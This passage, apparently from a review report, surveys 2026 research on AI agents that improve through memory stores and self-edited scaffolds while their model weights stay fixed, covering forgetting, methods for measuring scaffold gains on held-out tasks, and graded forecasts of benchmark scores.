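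The store raised the success rate by 34 percentage points. Tu labels this comparison exploratory because it was not a preregistered main test. A preregistered main test compared two differently trained copies, only one of which had the store, and found a gain of 23 points. On a second, harder task, the gain was 6 points (95% confidence interval −4.5 to +16.4), which could have been chance. Even so, on the first task, someone who checked only the weights would have missed most of what the system could do.

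The choice of tasks matters as much as the reset. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a customer-service agent 97 simulated banking tasks, four times each. The agent started with an empty memory and wrote down a rule for later use after each conversation. In one version of the experiment, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

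Running on the model Mistral Large, the agent succeeded 1.6 times as often as a version without memory when it learned from verdicts, and 2.6 times as often when it learned from corrections. But the improvement was on repeated tasks, and the agent had sometimes already seen the answer. This counts as learning by the definition above and is useful in a bank where the same problems recur, but it is little evidence of how the agent would do on new problems. All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, although they have released their test code and data.

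### What happens when the tasks change

In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep what they learn when their tasks change. *Continual learning* means learning new kinds of tasks one after another without losing the ability to do earlier ones. Neural networks often forget earlier tasks when their weights change, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Chen and colleagues froze the weights of Gemini 3.6 Flash and let only the scaffold change.

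They built four streams of tasks, each of which moves through its groups in blocks of 50:

- *Topic drift*: the agent answers questions about three databases in turn.
- *Workflow drift*: the tools stay the same, but the right way to use them changes. In the first block, users leave out details and the agent should ask for them. In the second, users supply everything and the agent loses marks for needless questions.
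- *Domain drift*: the agent moves from science experiments in a text world to tool use, then to a database.
- *Compound drift*: four blocks combine these changes.

Nobody told the agent when a block ended or that the tasks would change. At the end of each block, the researchers froze the scaffold and tested it on separate tasks from every group in the stream, eight times per task.

Let A[t, k] be the accuracy on group k after t training tasks, and B_k the accuracy with the starting scaffold. The main measures are:

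plasticity: P_k = A[end of k's block, k] − B_k

interference: I_k = average drop below B_k before k's block begins

forgetting: F_k = drop in A from the end of k's block to the end of the stream

stability: S = −(average I_k + average F_k)

terminal advantage = average of A[end of stream, k] − B_k

Terminal advantage is another name for the reset test, which compares the same model with the final scaffold and with the original one. Interference is a form of negative transfer, in which practice at one task makes the agent worse at another. The interference formula counts only drops in performance, so a method gets no credit for stability when practice on one group of tasks helps with a group the agent hasn't seen yet.

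These are the averages over the four streams, in percentage points. The starting scaffold scored 62.0%.

| Method | What it changes | Plasticity | Stability | Terminal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | A store of lessons, from which it retrieves the closest match | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.5 |
| GEPA | A section of the prompt that every task shares | +6.2 | −4.3 | +3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | Prompt, memory, skills and control code | +2.2 | −2.1 | +1.4 |

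So all three methods learned a little on average. On topic drift, they learned almost nothing or got worse, with terminal advantages ranging from −1.7 to +0.3. GEPA gained the most from each block, then lost the most when the stream moved to the next one.

Workflow drift shows how that happens. After the block of tasks with missing details, GEPA's accuracy on those tasks was 15.5 points above the start, and the agent asked for clarification in 29.8% of runs. A reviewer who tested the agent then would have concluded that it had learned to ask before acting. Over the next fifty tasks, GEPA rewrote the prompt for users who supply every detail. Afterward, the agent asked in only 11.2% of runs, and its gain on the earlier tasks had fallen to 2.5 points.

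Some of the harm came before the agent had encountered any of the affected tasks. In compound drift, two blocks of database work led GEPA to add instructions to explore and test before answering. These instructions lowered the agent's score on the missing-details tasks by 6.8 points because they encouraged it to look things up when it should have asked the user.

A separate memory store helped when the tasks were very different. ReasoningBank showed no forgetting on domain drift, since a question about a database rarely resembles a science experiment. But requests with missing details look almost the same as complete ones. By the end of workflow drift, 52% of runs on the missing-details tasks retrieved a lesson from the wrong group, and an advantage had shrunk from 12.5 points to 4.5.

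Meta-Harness looks more stable than GEPA partly because it often didn't change. It accepts an edit only if validation accuracy on the current block improves, and on topic and workflow drift this check rejected at least half of the edits. Without the check, stability on workflow drift fell from −0.5 to −5.5. This is a decent argument for testing edits before keeping them, but a check that uses only current tasks can't protect older skills.

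Forgetting wasn't inevitable. On domain drift, GEPA added new sections to its prompt and left the science sections intact, and its advantage on the science tasks grew from 4.7 to 7.5 points after the science block ended. On compound drift, it condensed seven database sections into one, and its gain on one of the databases disappeared. Ren and colleagues write in one place that scaffold changes avoid the risk of catastrophic forgetting, and in another that such changes don't eliminate forgetting. Chen and colleagues' results support the second statement.

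### Is "learning" the right word?

One complaint is that these systems merely search or retrieve. Researchers can check the retrieval claim directly by giving the comparison agent a library too. In Tablan and colleagues' experiment, the memoryless agent could search all of the roughly 700 policy documents that governed its tasks, so the other agent's gain came from what it had added. Chen and colleagues tested on tasks absent from training, so those improvements didn't come from stored answers either.

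Search is harder to separate from learning, because training a neural network is itself a search for weights that give better results. A prompt that an optimiser finds by trial and error still affects later tasks. A search may find an edit that helps only on its practice tasks. That risk is a reason to test the edit on other tasks, but it doesn't show that the system has stayed the same.

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) make a more serious objection in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. They compare an agent's memory to a diary, which helps only a person who consults it. The notes don't change the model, so without them it is no more competent than it was on the first day. Some researchers argue that a model effectively trains itself while it reads examples in its prompt, but Xu and colleagues reply that this effect disappears when the examples are removed.

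They also argue that notes are an inefficient way to learn how to combine ideas. Suppose a field has k concepts, and the agent must learn what happens when any two of them meet. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. If the store holds n of them, and the frozen model gets at most a share a of the others right, then

accuracy ≤ n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If a is 60%, an agent needs n/N to be at least (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75, or about 3,700 stored examples, to reach 90% accuracy. A model that could learn the underlying rule in its weights might need far fewer, because the number would depend on how complex the rule is. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't apply if the frozen model can already work out the rule from a few examples, and that they haven't tested it on a leading model with equal computation on both sides.

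Evidence is mixed on whether lessons work better stored in a model's weights or outside them. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which storing lessons in the weights worked better, especially on unfamiliar types of question. Tu found the opposite. The external memory store added 34 points, while training the model on the behaviour of its memory-equipped version added 1 point, which was not statistically significant. However, Tu's test of the training was too weak to rule out a useful effect.

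Xu and colleagues are right about M, but users deal with S. They say that the system with its memory "may improve substantially". They propose testing agents with the acquired notes withheld, which is one half of the reset test. That half shows what the model has absorbed, and the other half shows what the system can do with its notes. An agent in use normally has its notes, so the full system is the one to forecast and oversee. The diary comparison also fails in one respect, because an agent's notes can help a model that didn't write them. When Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large the store that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, its success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points. Giving Mistral Large's store to Claude Sonnet 5 raised its success rate by 6.6 points. Both models were working on the tasks that the stores came from.

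Whether the agent or the engineer did the learning depends on which of them supplied the content of the change. Engineers build the loop, choose the tasks and decide what counts as success, but they make the same choices when they train a model, and few people would say that they learned what the model knows. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agent worked out from a series of passes and failures that it should ask about missing details, without an engineer telling it to.

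The objection is stronger when people supply the answers. In Tablan and colleagues' experiment, corrections helped much more than verdicts did, and that extra gain owes a lot to whoever knew the right answer. The system still learned the answer, as a pupil learns from a teacher, but an agent that depends on corrections will learn only as fast as someone can provide them.

### What turns on the label

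The label helps a forecaster judge what sets the pace of improvement. Engineers' fixes depend on when a company has time to write them, and they usually arrive in a new version of the product. System-level learning depends on how much the agent is used and how good its feedback is. It can also go backwards, as it did when Chen and colleagues changed the tasks, so a forecast needs to allow for losses as well as gains. If each installation keeps its own memory, copies of the same product may come to behave differently, whereas a shared store can pass one agent's lesson to all the others immediately.

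A regulator should be wary of borrowing any of the research definitions. A rule that covered only changes to the weights would miss all the gains in this section from stored lessons or edited prompts. If the rule covered only changes made under the agent's autonomous control, a company might escape it by having an employee click "approve" on every edit, even though the agent would behave the same way. The separate legal test of a substantial modification doesn't depend on the word "learning".

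An engineer's fix can make an agent as dangerous as a learned change can, so a safety review needs to cover both. But a learned change may have no author who can explain it, and nobody can run the reset test unless the operator keeps a copy of the earlier scaffold.

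## Measure how much the agent gained with its model unchanged

The reset test, like any other measure of fixed-weight gain, subtracts one score from another. But a score also depends on which tasks the agent tried, how much computation it used and chance. Among the self-editing loops that researchers measured in 2026, one left its agent unable to solve anything, and another raised scores by 80% over a rival method. A tester has to work out how much of such a result came from the scaffold.

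### How much a scaffold can matter

Some of the largest scaffold effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small grid games. The agent gets a list of possible actions but no rules and no stated goal, so it has to experiment. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, give the scoring rule. If people finish a level in b actions and the agent finishes it in a, then

level score = min(100 × (b/a)², 115)

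The agent scores zero on a level that it doesn't finish within 5b actions. If it needs twice as many actions as a person, it scores 25 on the level. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game can't exceed 100. A scaffold can therefore raise the score by finishing more levels or just by using fewer actions.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a scaffold for unfamiliar environments like these. The agent writes a program that predicts what each action will do. The scaffold checks the program against every move so far, searches inside it for a plan, and then carries out the plan one action at a time, stopping at the first wrong prediction. These are the scores on the 25 public games:

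| Model and reasoning effort | Ordinary coding scaffold | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

The same four configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in the benchmark's own basic scaffold, which provides no tools. Schema looks best in that comparison, but the coding scaffolds are a fairer baseline because they are ready-made products. Schema improves on them by 34.4 to 40.7 points, and the details of its design account for a good part of that improvement. On the ten hardest games, Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full scaffold, 58.8% when it described the game in prose instead of a program, and 52.4% without the check on each prediction.

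The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, found a similar spread for a single model on a single day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which doesn't depend on the model's provider, and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other models. Plotting the two scores as a before and an after would wrongly show a large improvement over time.

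People designed these scaffolds, so the results show that a better scaffold exists for the same model, but the agent may not be able to find it on its own. Lehmann and Vahdati point to Tycho, a scaffold that people helped to develop, which scores 100 on every public game with Claude Opus 5. The scaffolds that Opus 5 built and revised alone, at the same effort setting, averaged 39.95 on twenty of those games. Tycho's developers used the public games to choose their design, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

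### A procedure for measuring the gain

The quantity to estimate is

G = score(M, H_new) − score(M, H_old)

with both scores from the same held-out tasks and the same budget of computation. *Held-out tasks* gave no feedback to the process that changed the agent. *Development tasks* are the ones that did. If engineers also edited the scaffold between the two dates, G includes their work, and the reset test can separate it from what the agent learned.

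1. Freeze the model version and record its settings. Otherwise a silent update will look like a better scaffold. Reasoning effort can matter as much as the version. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, the first scaffolds that Claude Opus 5 built averaged 11.7 when it built and played at high effort, and 31.3 at extra-high effort. If the supplier offers no fixed version, the tester should run the old and new scaffolds side by side, so that an update affects both.

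2. Save every version of the scaffold. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEAGym*, ran Agentic Harness Engineering, the file-editing loop of Lin and colleagues, on a mixture of command-line tasks and hard academic questions. The original agent solved 34 of its 80 development tasks, and the final one solved 43. In between, after the fourth of five passes through the tasks, a faulty edit to the message-handling code cut the total to 6. A tester with only the first and last versions would have missed a failure that could have hit users. In another run, which used only the academic questions, the last version solved nothing at all, although an earlier one had gained 7.3 points on held-out tasks. An operator who had kept only the latest version would have lost that gain.

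3. Split the tasks before the loop starts. A score on development tasks partly measures how well the edits fit those particular tasks. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, use three sets. The agent that edits the scaffold sees detailed results on development tasks, only an overall score on *validation* tasks, and nothing from the test tasks. The test data sits behind a separate server, so the editor couldn't read it even if it ignored its instructions. In most runs, the chosen scaffold's test score was lower than the best validation score that the editor had seen. Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one, although the test tasks may also have been harder.

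4. Match the computation. If the new scaffold makes five attempts at each task, the old one should get five attempts too. Without this step, the tester may credit a clever design for what was really a larger bill. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, found that every evolved scaffold they tested cost more to run than the one it started from. (Forecasters can also convert a gain into the extra training computation that would produce it, its compute-equivalent gain.)

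5. Repeat the runs. Lehmann and Vahdati tested one unchanged scaffold ten times on the same twenty games, and its scores had a standard deviation of 3.99 points. If two scaffolds both vary that much, the difference between one test of each has a standard deviation of 3.99 × √2, or about 5.6 points. An apparent gain of five points could easily be chance. This kind of noise also gives a basis for setting review thresholds.

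6. Report what the gain cost, both to find and to use. In the same study, two revisions cut the average cost of a game from $10.30 to $7.57, which sounds like progress. But half of the 18 scaffolds that became cheaper also scored lower. One fell from 43.95 to 21.99 as its cost dropped from $31.39 to $7.18 per game.

If the search gives erratic results, it needs to be repeated as well as the test. Ursekar and colleagues ran each combination of editing model, coding scaffold and task twice. In one case, GPT-5.6 Terra closed 27% of the gap to a perfect score in one run and none in the other. Someone who ran only one search could have concluded either that the agent improved or that it didn't, however carefully they tested the result.

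Full repetition is expensive, though. Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment cost at least $18,129 at list prices, and they estimate that ten tests of every scaffold would have cost about $145,000. They repeated three chosen cases instead. The repeats confirmed one large gain and one large loss, but left a change near zero unresolved. If an operator has a limited budget, it makes sense to repeat tests on the versions that people might use.

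Scores from different benchmarks need one more adjustment. Ursekar and colleagues divide each gain by the room that was left:

g = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

On OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, the starting scaffold scored 0.341 and the best editor achieved g = 0.63, which gives a final score of 0.341 + 0.63 × 0.659, or about 0.76. The noise on each benchmark was estimated by testing the same scaffold twice, and any difference smaller than that noise is treated as unresolved. For OfficeQA, the noise is 0.045.

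### The adaptation gap

Lehmann and Vahdati followed most of this procedure to test whether models can improve scaffolds they wrote themselves. Each model began with little more than documentation and a way to call itself. It used a fixed coding tool to write a complete scaffold for playing ARC-AGI-3 games, then played five development games in that scaffold. It received the scaffold's source code, scores, costs and full records of play, revised the scaffold, and then played and revised once more. No person edited the code or gave advice between stages.

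The study made three independent attempts at each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, producing 27 lineages of three scaffolds each. Every scaffold played all 25 public games, for a total of 2,025 game evaluations. The model had received no feedback from 20 of those games.

After two revisions, the average score had risen by 8.42 points on the development games and 2.80 points on the held-out games. The *adaptation gap* is the first gain minus the second:

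adaptation gap = 8.42 − 2.80 = 5.62 points

A positive gap means that the development games overstate the improvement. Two-thirds of the apparent gain didn't carry over. The original scaffolds scored about the same on both sets of games (26.13 and 24.54), so the gap isn't explained by the development games being easier. The difference appeared only after the models started revising the scaffolds.

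The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have done nothing on average or may have helped a fair amount. The interval for the gap runs from 1.78 to 9.77, which excludes zero. The experiment is therefore better evidence that development scores exaggerate than for or against a real gain. Results also varied by lineage, with fifteen gaining on the held-out games and twelve losing, though most of these changes were smaller than five points.

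The models also never left a scaffold alone. They had permission to keep the old version, yet each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati went back and asked what would have happened if someone had chosen among the three saved versions by their scores on the development games:

| Version used | Held-out score | Gain | Lineages that got worse | Cost per game |
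|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the original | 24.54 | 0 | 0 | $10.30 |
| Always the second revision | 27.34 | +2.80 | 12 | $7.57 |
| Best on development games | 29.06 | +4.53 | 5 | $9.15 |
| Best on held-out games | 30.66 | +6.13 | 0 | $9.80 |

The development games could help here even though they had badly exaggerated the gain, because scores can be too high and still put the versions in roughly the right order. The rule went back to the original scaffold in nine lineages and to the first revision in six, which removed more than half of the losses. The extra gain came entirely from avoiding some of the worse scaffolds, without any model having to write a better one.

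The rule in the bottom row can't be used in practice, because it uses the held-out scores to choose. The rule in the row above needs a fresh test, since Lehmann and Vahdati devised it after seeing the results. It beat always using the second revision by 1.72 points, with an interval of 0.38 to 3.67.

### Would more attempts have done as well?

A loop that revises a scaffold also makes a lot of attempts at the tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether the revisions add anything to the attempts. They gave four methods a budget of five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks:

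- *Parallel sampling* makes five independent attempts at a task and picks one.
- *Sequential refinement* makes five attempts in turn, each with a summary of the one before.
- *Harness evolution* uses the attempts to revise one scaffold for all the tasks. Wang and colleagues used Agentic Harness Engineering for this.
- *Harness scaling* revises a separate scaffold for each task.

They ran the comparison once with no access to the tasks' tests, so the model had to judge its own work, and once with the tests. These are averages over three models:

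| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the starting scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Harness evolution did slightly worse than no evolution when the agent had to judge its own work. With tests, it gained about two points, while parallel sampling gained fourteen. The figures with tests somewhat overstate the gain from parallel sampling, because the same tests chose the answer and graded it. They show how much five tries can help when the operator can recognise a correct answer, which isn't possible in every job.

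The comparison also leaves out a practical advantage of scaffolds. Once the search has finished, a good scaffold needs only one attempt at each new task, while parallel sampling needs five. An operator with thousands of similar tasks might accept a lower score to avoid the extra attempts, but only if the scaffold helps with new tasks.

Wang and colleagues used 45 of the 89 tasks to evolve the harness, chose the best version on another 10, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

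Wang and colleagues' experiment was a hard test for Agentic Harness Engineering. They allowed five rounds of editing and one attempt per task, while Lin and colleagues allowed ten rounds and at least two attempts. They also switched off the component that collects ideas from outside sources, because it could import a scaffold already tuned to the benchmark. Each of the 34 test tasks is worth about 3 points, so the experiment could miss a small gain. The result still undermines the assumption that a few rounds of editing will produce a generally better agent.

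The results on ARC-AGI-3 look very different. There, Wang and colleagues compared harness scaling with sequential refinement, giving each method a budget of 2,000 actions. Both methods started from a simplified version of VISTA, a strong human-designed scaffold.

| Model | Sequential refinement | Scaffold with editable memory | Fully editable scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
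| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

The fully editable scaffold outperformed sequential refinement by about 80% for both models. Agents wrote tools to compare screens and mark routes, and on one game Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100. On a set of longer computer games from EdgeBench, the improvement was 13.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4.

These gains are consistent with the flat result on Terminal-Bench, because the agent was adapting its scaffold to the game it was playing. The experiment shows that rewriting a scaffold can be a very good use of computation on a long, unfamiliar problem, but it doesn't show lasting self-improvement, because nobody then tried the scaffold on a new game.

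### Limiting what the search keeps

One way to reduce a search's overfitting to its development tasks is to set a stricter standard for keeping edits. Xia and colleagues do this in a method called RRSI, for "regularized recursive self-improvement". In machine learning, regularization means restricting a model during training so that it doesn't fit chance patterns in the data. RRSI restricts the search but still lets it edit every part of the scaffold.

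Each proposal may contain only a limited number of edits, and the limit shrinks as the search goes on, which makes it easier to tell which edit helped. The editor sees a history of what it has tried and what failed. Before a proposed scaffold gets a full test, a language model acting as a critic reads the changes and rejects any that mention specific tasks or answers. In the main experiments, the critic was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that proposed the edits. The scaffold must then meet a minimum score:

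new score ≥ best score so far − δ

Here δ is the noise that Xia and colleagues measured by testing the original scaffold repeatedly. This rule stops the search from drifting downhill through a series of small losses that each look like chance. When a gain is larger than δ, the scaffold must also justify its cost:

percentage increase in tokens ≤ β₀ + β₁ × gain in score

The two β values set how much extra cost a gain can justify. Finally, the method marks parts of the scaffold for removal if they haven't helped lately.

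Xia and colleagues developed scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 legal tasks. They then tested them on 40 other legal tasks and on three benchmarks of general office work that the search had never used:

| Scaffold | Legal tasks used in the search | Other legal tasks | Office benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Search with no restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
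| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The unrestricted search scores best in the first column but barely improves on the original in the third. RRSI gained least on the tasks it practised on and most on the unfamiliar ones. The two methods scored about the same on the other legal tasks, so a tester who had held out tasks only from the same benchmark would have had little reason to prefer either. Meta-Harness, starting from the same scaffold, gained 3.6 points in the first column and about one in the third.

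Lehmann and Vahdati's formula gives the unrestricted search an adaptation gap of 3.4 − 0.6 = 2.8 points on the office benchmarks and RRSI a gap of 1.1 − 3.9 = −2.8. A negative gap is encouraging, but the original scaffold already scored 89.4 on the legal tasks, which left much less room to improve there than on the office benchmarks.

The gap also appeared in programming. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the model, RRSI gained 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which it had used for the search, but 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which it hadn't. The largest gain on any benchmark not used in the search was 4.7 points, for Opus 4.8 on one of the three office benchmarks. So even a careful search can produce a reported gain several times as large as the improvement users would notice on other work.

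RRSI's results also leave Wang and colleagues' question open. On the legal tasks, the RRSI scaffold used about 55% more tokens per attempt than the original scaffold, and the main comparison doesn't give the original extra attempts to make up the difference. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that evolution "does buy part of its gain with test-time compute".

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they started from different places and tested different things. These are their held-out gains, in percentage points or points on the benchmark's own scale:

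| Study and test tasks | Starting score | Length of the search | Version tested | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehmann and Vahdati, ARC-AGI-3 | 24.5 | 2 revisions | The last | +2.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.2 | 5 rounds | Best on 10 validation tasks | 0.0 |
| Xia and colleagues, office benchmarks | 39.7 | 20 to 40 rounds | Result of the restricted search | +3.9 |
| Zheng and colleagues, mixed tasks | 40.0 | 20 updates | Best on 35 validation tasks | +9.1 |
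| Ursekar and colleagues, OfficeQA, best editor | 34.1 | Editor's choice, within a budget | Editor's choice | about +41 |

Differences in room for improvement best explain the last row. Ursekar and colleagues start from simple scaffolds that they deliberately left untuned, so an editor can gain a lot by adding features most products already have. The best editor closed 63% of the distance to a perfect score on OfficeQA but only 29% on Terminal-Bench. Wang and colleagues suspect that a scaffold can add little on Terminal-Bench, because a model with a command line and a basic prompt can already solve most of the tasks it could solve with a better scaffold.

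But headroom doesn't guarantee a gain. Lehmann and Vahdati's agents had 75 points of headroom and gained fewer than three. Some of the models were too weak to use that headroom. Claude Sonnet 5 built poor scaffolds, which started at 0.14 or less, never reached 1, and still did badly when the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol used them to play the games. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna played poorly even with scaffolds that Sol had built.

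The quality of the feedback also matters. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, harness evolution cut GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7% when the model judged itself, and raised it from 75.9% to 78.6% when it could see test results. Zheng and colleagues varied how many tasks the agent attempted before each update. The held-out score rose by 9.1 points with 20 tasks per update, but fell by 14.5 points with 10 and by 16.4 points with 80. They think 10 tasks gave the editor too little evidence and 80 gave it too much to analyse. That is plausible, but each setting has only one result, so luck may account for some of the pattern.

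More detail doesn't always help either. In the Meta-Harness experiments, full run records helped far more than summaries. But in Ursekar and colleagues' study, editors that spent more of their time reading results tended to gain less, and they requested detailed records in only 7 of 111 runs. This is only a correlation, and an editor may read more because it is making little progress, so the controlled comparison in Meta-Harness remains the better evidence. On all four benchmarks, the editors with larger gains tried changes to more parts of the scaffold, such as its prompts, tools, retries and memory limits.

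A longer search gives the agent more chances both to improve and to break something. The run that lost 14.5 points in Zheng and colleagues' experiment completed 39 of its 40 updates, so a dashboard that counted successful updates would have shown almost no problems. RRSI ran for much longer than Lehmann and Vahdati's two revisions, but it also checked every proposal for noise and cost before keeping it.

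The selection rule is the easiest of these factors for an operator to change, because it requires only saved versions and a willingness to reject new ones, not a stronger model or better tasks. But the operator still needs good evidence to apply it. Zheng and colleagues tested another method, TF-GRPO, that gained 17.1 points on its validation tasks, the same as Agentic Harness Engineering. A rule based only on validation scores would have rated the two methods equal, but TF-GRPO gained only 3.6 points on held-out tasks of the same kind and lost 2.5 on unfamiliar subjects, where Agentic Harness Engineering gained 6.3.

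A measured gain also applies only to the model it was measured with. When Zheng and colleagues ran other models in the scaffold that had evolved with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a GLM model gained 7.3 points on the held-out tasks and GPT-5.4 lost 3.6. An operator who switches models therefore has to measure the scaffold's effect again.

Model releases can affect the gain even when the agent's own model stays the same, because another model may be editing the agent's scaffold. Ursekar and colleagues tested five successive GPT releases as the editor, keeping the OfficeQA agent's model, starting scaffold and search budget fixed. The share of the possible improvement that the editor achieved rose from 3% with the first release to 49% with the last.

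## Forecast capability between model releases

A measured gain describes an agent only on the day of the test, so deciding whether the next test can wait three months requires a forecast. Most published methods forecast the next model rather than the next scaffold. These methods can still help with an agent whose model stays the same, as long as the forecaster knows how much of the trend comes from scaffold progress.

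### From release date to benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to forecast the best score that any model will reach on a benchmark by a given date. The method they used for agents has two steps. It first predicts a model's Elo rating, which comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. It then predicts the benchmark score from the rating:

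rating = a × release date + b

score = σ(c × rating + d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The first equation is a straight line, fitted only to models that no earlier model had beaten. The second is an S-shaped curve, because a score can't go above 100%.

The researchers tested the methods on 38 existing models by fitting the equations to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points with the Elo step and 12.5 points when they predicted scores directly from dates. A different intermediate measure, which summarises a model's results on many benchmarks, had a slightly lower error of 8.2 points, but Elo ratings were available for nearly every leading model. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the results provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts made a year ahead.

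Neither equation has a term for the scaffold, but the scaffold affects the scores used to fit the second one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts. For the *low-elicitation* forecast, they ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. The scaffold stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The *high-elicitation* forecast added the best results from public leaderboards, where almost every entry used a different scaffold. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

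They published in February 2025, so the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified can now be graded:

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold, January 2026 | 54% | 77.8% (Claude Opus 4.5, listed for February 2026) |
| Best public scaffold, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) |
| Date of 90%, simple scaffold | January 2028 | By 1 September 2026, when the top score was 97.0% |
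| Date of 90%, best public scaffold | March 2026 (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027) | By 1 September 2026 |

The 77.8% comes from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a collection of published results. The 80.9% comes from There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, which lists developers' own figures. The 97.0%, for Claude Opus 5, comes from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

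The low forecast was therefore about 24 points too low, and the high one about 6 points too high. In the list kept by There's An AI For That, the first model to reach 87% did so in April 2026, three months later than forecast. The larger error was in the gap between the two forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues expected a good scaffold to add 33 points by January 2026, but it added only about 3 for Claude Opus 4.5. Developers may have trained their models to do things that once needed a scaffold, such as planning, checking and trying again. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out models trained to reason at length, which were new at the time.

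The grades are approximate. The later tests used mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-bench describes as "just a simple ReAct agent loop" with only a command line. This is similar but not identical to the scaffold in the forecast. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that some developers left out problems that wouldn't run reliably. The problems also come from public code, so newer models may have seen some of the answers in training. None of these issues seems likely to explain a 24-point error by itself, but seeing answers in training could account for part of it.

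On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the two forecasts for January 2026 were much closer together, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues thought this was because few people had yet tried to build good scaffolds for it. A small difference between simple and elaborate scaffolds can therefore mean either that elaborate scaffolds don't help much or that few people have tried to build good ones.

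### Time horizons

Since benchmark scores stop at 100%, many forecasters prefer a measure with no fixed maximum. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's chart places each model at its release date, though the measurement may come well after. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that some models are never measured. METR has moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, so forecasters need to check that the results they compare come from the same set.

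If someone builds a scaffold in June that doubles the time horizon of a model released in January, the model's point on METR's chart does not change unless METR tests the model again.

METR takes most of its measurements with two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, before every step, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Sceptics have asked whether commercial coding agents would do better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this directly by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex.

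Neither commercial scaffold, Claude Code or Codex, was significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. The test was somewhat unfair to both products because people normally check on the products' work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more, but no user was there to respond.

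Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a different result on another set of programming problems. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus-2, a scaffold with only a command line, and 54.7% in Codex. The much smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% in Terminus-2 and 52.1% in Codex, and the difference for GPT-5 was about 25 points. METR also used GPT-5, so the disagreement must come from the tasks or from the scaffold that Codex was compared with. METR's comparison scaffold, Triframe, compares several possible actions before each step, which makes it a stronger baseline than a bare command line.

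To find out whether a popular product adds to METR's figure, a forecaster has to test it on the same kind of task that the forecast is about.

### Turn a scaffold gain into months

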